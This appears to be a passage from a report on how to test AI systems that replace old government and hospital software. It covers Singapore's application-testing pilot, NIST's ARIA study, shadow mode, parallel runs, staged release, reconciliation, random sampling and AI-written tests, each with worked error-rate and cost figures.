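The foundation's report describes a 2025 pilot in Singapore that paired 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation, a subsidiary of the government's technology agency, required the firms to test whole applications and not only the underlying models. Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred cases. Even if 300 independent cases all came out right, the true error rate could still be 1%.

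Thirteen of the 17 had major difficulty finding suitable test data. Changi General Hospital, where the application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up, had past records, but experts had to relabel some of them. Five of the 17 ran into confidentiality, privacy or security limits, and four could not see enough of the steps inside the application.

The testers at Changi originally compared the final recommendation with an expert's. They then added two checks on the steps before it. One examined the facts the model had extracted, and the other applied the medical guideline to those facts with ordinary code. If the recommendation is wrong, these checks help show whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. Similar checks in a benefit service would look at the stored income as well as the award. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is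 good evidence of what testing requires but not of how many faults it finds.

### Test copies and realistic data

Some old systems have no test copy, and building one may mean buying another mainframe licence or paying the supplier to rebuild an installation that nobody has set up for years. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises testers to reproduce connected tools faithfully and isolate the test from live services. It also recommends checking downstream systems, such as whether a file changed correctly, and comparing what an agent did with what it reported.

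A simulator can stand in for the missing system, but it reflects its builder's beliefs about that system. If the builder wrongly thinks the case system accepts four-weekly pay, the simulator will accept it too, and the test will pass. Replaying the old system's recorded responses avoids this problem, but only for situations in the recordings. A department can also enter invented claimants in the live system, provided it can keep them out of payments and official statistics.

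The most useful test records belong to real people, which raises privacy problems. Staff can remove names and shift dates, but this may hide the fault. The shifted dates in the Boston hospital's public data helped hide the effect of its new codes. Invented records avoid the privacy problem but contain only the oddities someone thought to include.

People also use a service differently from a script. Researchers at NIST tested this in a pilot called ARIA, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe. Five organisations submitted seven chatbot applications. The researchers tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to make them break their rules, and with people using them normally. NIST (2025) gives these example scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk:

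| Application's task | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discussing television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Planning meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The fixed prompts made the travel application look safer than it did with people, and the meal planner look riskier. The scripts were short, with only five prompts for travel, and longer ones might produce results closer to those with people. These applications were not connected to old government systems. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type.

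### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, an AI model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. This exposes differences between the records a team uses to test the model and the records that exist when the model has to run.

A hospital trust in London found a large difference when it tried to predict how many intensive care beds planned operations would require. Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*, trained two models on past operations: a basic one that used routine clinical data, and a fuller one that added information from booking and preassessment forms. They then ran both models silently for three weeks in 2024, covering 710 operations. The table shows the typical error, in beds, for predictions one day ahead at one of the three sites.

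| Method | Past records | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Fuller model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Existing bed requests | 0.96 | 1.64 |

On past records, the existing bed requests did best and the basic model did worst, but the order reversed on live data. A team that relied on the historical test would have chosen the wrong model. The forms were 85% to 95% complete in the past records but only 45% to 55% complete when the models ran, because staff had not yet entered the information.

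At another site, however, the existing requests were more accurate than both models on live data, with an error of 0.97 beds against 1.46 for the basic model. Three weeks was also too short to calculate confidence intervals for these errors, so the gap between the two models could be partly due to chance.

An AI agent that reads clinical notes for side effects of cancer treatment also did worse in a silent run than on past records. According to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, it processed 884 notes between May and July 2025, and its severity ratings matched human review in 62% of notes. The researchers attributed the decline to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

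Many silent trials do not check whether the AI was right in practice. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found at the site. These trials have no formal guidelines, and the reviewers called for some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Prospective trials of any kind are uncommon for medical AI. Only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US regulator had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

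Shadow mode cannot show how staff will respond, since they do not see the output. It would not have exposed the error in London, where a reviewer saved the wrong version of a summary. Shadow mode also works less well for agents than for models that produce a score. An agent's second step often depends on the result of its first, but in shadow mode the first step changes nothing. If the agent "updates" an address and then reads the record back, it will find the old address and may try again.

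### Parallel runs

During a parallel run, only the old system pays people, and staff examine the cases where the two systems' results differ. Because the data arrive as they do in ordinary work, a parallel run can reveal timing problems, such as Phoenix's trouble with late pay changes. In shadow mode, someone must supply the right answers, but a parallel run uses the old system's results as a first approximation.

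That approximation fails when both systems make the same mistake, as would happen if a new program were built to reproduce averaged income. A difference may also mean that the old system was wrong, so staff have to investigate. If a payroll of 290,000 people produced differences in 1% of cases and each took 20 minutes to resolve, the work would take about 970 hours per payday, or roughly 13 full-time staff on a two-week pay cycle.

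The old system and its experts also have to stay, which is expensive. Canada has shortened its planned overlap between pay systems partly for that reason. If the old and new systems cannot share a data feed, staff have to enter everything twice, and their typing errors will show up as differences between the two.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the new system takes over for a small group first. If a fault affects one person in 1,000 on a payroll of 430,000, releasing the system to 4,300 people would harm about four of them. The chance that the group includes at least one affected person is

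1 − 0.999⁴³⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Releasing it to everyone would harm about 430 people. Releasing it in stages limits the harm only if somebody notices the four people affected in the smaller stage before the next one begins. Phoenix had two stages, and its executives cut the gap between them to two months.

The choice of the first group is a compromise. Gartner advised Canada to begin with departments that had simpler pay, which limits the harm but reveals little about complicated pay. A random group gives better evidence but exposes a larger number of difficult cases to an unproven system. A small group puts little load on the service, so a trial with 1,000 visitors would not have shown that HealthCare.gov's login system could not handle enough users.

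Staged release can find problems that come from the setting where people use a tool. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial methods, describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on past images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting led it to reject images, and slow internet connections made it time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. Shadow mode might have caught the rejected images but would have shown less about the disruption.

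A department also needs a way to return to the old system. If the first group's records exist only in the new system, staff have to copy recent changes into the old one before switching back. That copying is another connection, and the programme should test it before the first release.

### Reconciliation

Comparing totals finds lost records, but a duplicate can hide a loss. If one system sends 1,000 payments, and one is lost while another arrives twice, both systems still count 1,000. The sums of money also match if the two payments were for the same amount. Comparing lists of record numbers reveals both errors.

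Every record sent should end up in one of three places:

sent = acted on + rejected + still waiting.

Anything left over is missing. The rejected and waiting records need an owner and a time limit, or they can become another unknown queue.

Old systems may assign a new number to each record, so the connecting software has to store both the new number and the original. If the receiving system loads its files overnight, comparing the two systems in the afternoon will show records as missing that arrive by morning. Staff who receive false alarms every day will probably stop reading them.

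Reconciliation costs less than most of the other methods because it needs only two lists and a program to compare them. The evidence for it comes more from recorded failures, including the orders lost in Spokane and the cases missing from England's COVID-19 spreadsheet, than from trials. It would not have detected the fault in Robodebt, where every annual total arrived intact.

### Incident reports and routine samples

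Incident reporting catches problems no one listed in advance, because the people affected can report a problem without knowing which test the programme left out. The reports are useful only if staff can record that an AI tool was involved and someone compares reports from different offices to find shared faults. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, change or retire their models in routine use.

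People cannot report an error they never notice, so the number of reports is a poor estimate of the number of errors. A department can supplement reports by checking a random sample of finished cases. If it checks 80 cases a month, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰, where p is the share of cases that are wrong. This is 98% if 5% of cases are wrong, but only 55% if 1% are wrong, so a rarer fault may take several months to find.

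### AI as a testing tool

Language models can reduce the work of preparing these tests by reading an old program and listing the files it uses, the rules it applies and the values it accepts. Omissions are hard to spot from the list alone, so engineers should compare it with an independent source, such as the transfer logs.

Suppose the model lists 180 files, the logs show 200, and 162 files appear in both. The model has found 162 of the 200 logged files, or 81%. If it is equally good at finding files that are not in the logs, the total number is about

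180 × 200 / 162 ≈ 222.

The two lists together contain 218 different files, so about four would be missing from both. The true number could be higher if some files are hard to find by either method.

Several testers in Singapore's pilot used language models to write test cases. For a road safety chatbot, a model wrote questions from the document the chatbot relied on. Testers of an airport chatbot worked with the airport's staff to invent types of users, then generated many prompts for them. Most testers also used models to judge answers, and human experts checked a sample. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that model judges were necessary but needed careful design and calibration.

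Tests that a model writes from old code will treat the code's mistakes as correct, and tests it writes from a specification can miss whatever the specification omits. It is safer to have the model suggest unusual inputs and to take the expected results from another source, as with translated code.

AI-written connections also need tests beyond a simple check. *ArrivalBench* (2026) examined data pipelines written by AI agents. These programs load records from one system into another, and they can pass a test on one fixed set of data but still fail when a record arrives twice. In one experiment, the researchers told three models to insert an event only if it was not already present. The smallest and the most advanced models then had no failures, but the middle one failed in 54.4% of runs.

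The middle model's pipelines compared each new event with the stored ones but did not look for duplicates within the arriving batch. If a batch contained the same event twice, neither copy was in storage yet, so the pipeline inserted both. If the events had been payments, someone would have been paid twice. The researchers had believed their instruction was complete, and this model followed it most literally. The instruction did cut the smallest model's failure rate by 50.9 percentage points.

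The experiment ran 40 tasks five times each. Even for models with no observed failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was 7.5% (3/40). Repeating a task adds little evidence about other tasks, so 200 clean runs do not justify a bound of 1.5% (3/200). The same reasoning applies to a department that tests 40 claims five times each.

### Paying for the tests

Expert time can cost more than computing. If an expert needs ten minutes to work out the correct award for one claim, 3,000 claims take 500 hours. Testing 30,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, about three years of one person's work, and lower the upper bound on the error rate only from 0.1% to 0.01%. At some point testing more cases becomes poor value, and the department may do better to spend the money on reconciliation or a slower release.

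The cost of running two systems is easier to see. At 2011-12 rates, running Britain's pension mainframe for three extra months would cost about £2.2 million, plus the pay of anyone investigating differences between the systems. For Phoenix, most of the cost would have been staff. Keeping the pay advisors for another year would have cost roughly C$70 million, the amount the government hoped to save annually. The delay would have paid for itself if it had cut the later C$540 million bill for fixes by about an eighth.

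This estimate leaves out the cost of keeping the old software running, which would make the delay more expensive. It also leaves out the harm to employees who went unpaid or had to repay money. A project's budget covers testing, but other people bear much of the cost of an undetected error, so a manager who looks only at the budget will tend to test too little.
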